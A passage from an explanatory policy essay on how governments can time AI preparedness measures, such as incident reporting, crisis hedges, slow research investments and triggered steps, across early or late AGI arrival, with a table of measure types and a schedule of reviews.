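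Governments should use different signs to decide when to act on different policies. The review ties security measures to what AI can demonstrably do, because a model that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen is dangerous even before anyone sells it. Policies for workers can wait for visible changes in jobs and wages. But governments need years to expand unemployment insurance and retraining, so they have to build that capacity before job losses appear. Support for research and training should continue whatever the forecasts are, since stopping and restarting it is expensive.

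The same review raises concerns about "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered benchmarks that were meant to stay hard for years, but no single result changed policy much. People struggle to choose good thresholds in advance and argue about what the results mean.

Thresholds can go out of date quickly. The review used FrontierMath as one of its indicators and described leading models as well below expert level on it, but the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. A government that had chosen that benchmark in April would have had about five months to prepare. It makes sense for a trigger to start a reassessment without fixing the response in advance, provided that the reassessment has a deadline. Without a deadline, officials can acknowledge each milestone and carry on as before.

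### A test in both directions

After METR's report on Anthropic, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't. He puts the odds of a SAR in 2027 a little below even, so by his estimate planners will probably need the fallback.

If applied to each project, the requirement to be ready in 2027 would rule out every doctorate and almost every new institute. It is more useful for judging a ministry's whole programme, which could pass by including some measures that would help before the end of 2027 and others that would still be worth having in 2035.

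Even a whole programme may not hold up if AGI comes early. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if companies build it in 2027, and he concludes that people need more time. On that view, no programme is adequate for an early arrival unless it includes some way to slow development. Most ministries have no power to do that, but they can still ask whether their early measures would be better for the country than none.

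New York's law holds up fairly well whether AGI comes early or late. Companies start reporting incidents in January 2027, and the duties continue indefinitely, with each large developer reviewing its safety framework at least once a year. However, reporting only alerts officials to a danger, so the state still needs a plan for responding. A crisis team funded only for 2027 could act quickly, but it would already have disbanded if AGI arrived slightly later.

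### Sorting the measures and reviewing them

Most measures fall into four groups, which need different timing.

| Group | Examples | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Worth doing at any date | Officials who can evaluate AI, incident reporting, tracking of AI capabilities, international forums | Start now, with the quickest parts first |
| Hedges for early arrival | Crisis plans, draft emergency powers, outside inspectors inside AI companies | Finish within a year and renew each year |
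| Slow investments | New research fields, institutes, training for students and officials | Start now and fund steadily |
| Triggered steps | Limits on companies' internal use of AI, larger unemployment benefits | Prepare now and decide after a review |

How much each group should get depends on how likely early arrival is and how much difference early work would make. The groups also overlap. New York has opened a centre for AI research and accountability at Binghamton University, which Governor Hochul announced in January 2026 with $55 million in donations and capital. A new centre will probably need years to build expertise, so it is mainly an investment that pays off slowly. But Infobae reports that it will also help the state review companies' safety frameworks, and it could begin that work in 2027.

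Work that takes years to produce results is the easiest to cut when short timelines are in the news, because it has nothing to show yet. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord includes major career changes and rising through a large organisation in this kind of work. He compares the situation to a race that might be a sprint or a marathon. A runner can't dawdle in either, but one who sprints from the start won't finish a marathon.

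A plan made in December 2026 will need frequent revision. RAND's review says annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on advanced AI, first came out in January 2025 and needed updates that October and November because AI was advancing too fast for a yearly report. The second full edition came out in February 2026.

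Reviewing everything every few months would cause a different problem, because forecasts can change faster than organisations. The Metaculus median for general AI moved by more than two years between June and October 2026. A ministry that reopened its ten-year programmes after every such move would finish none of them. It could limit what each review is allowed to change:

- **Every three months,** officials check the signs they have chosen, update their probabilities, and speed up or expand the hedges.
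- **Once a year,** they reconsider the whole programme. Only this review can close a slow investment.
- **Within weeks of a major surprise,** such as a report like METR's or a court decision that blocks a law, they decide whether to take any of the triggered steps.
- **At the end of 2027 and of 2028,** they compare what has happened with the forecasts they relied on, and change how much weight each forecaster gets.

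If no SAR or AGI has appeared by the review at the end of 2027, the finance ministry will want to know why it should pay for another year of emergency preparations. Officials could easily let the hedges lapse then, even though the forecast risk is higher for the coming year than it was for the year just ended. On the linear pool of Dana's, Emil's and Farah's forecasts, AGI has about a 5% chance of arriving in the first year and, if it doesn't, about an 8% chance of arriving in the second. The chance rises because all three forecasters put more probability on the second year than on the first.
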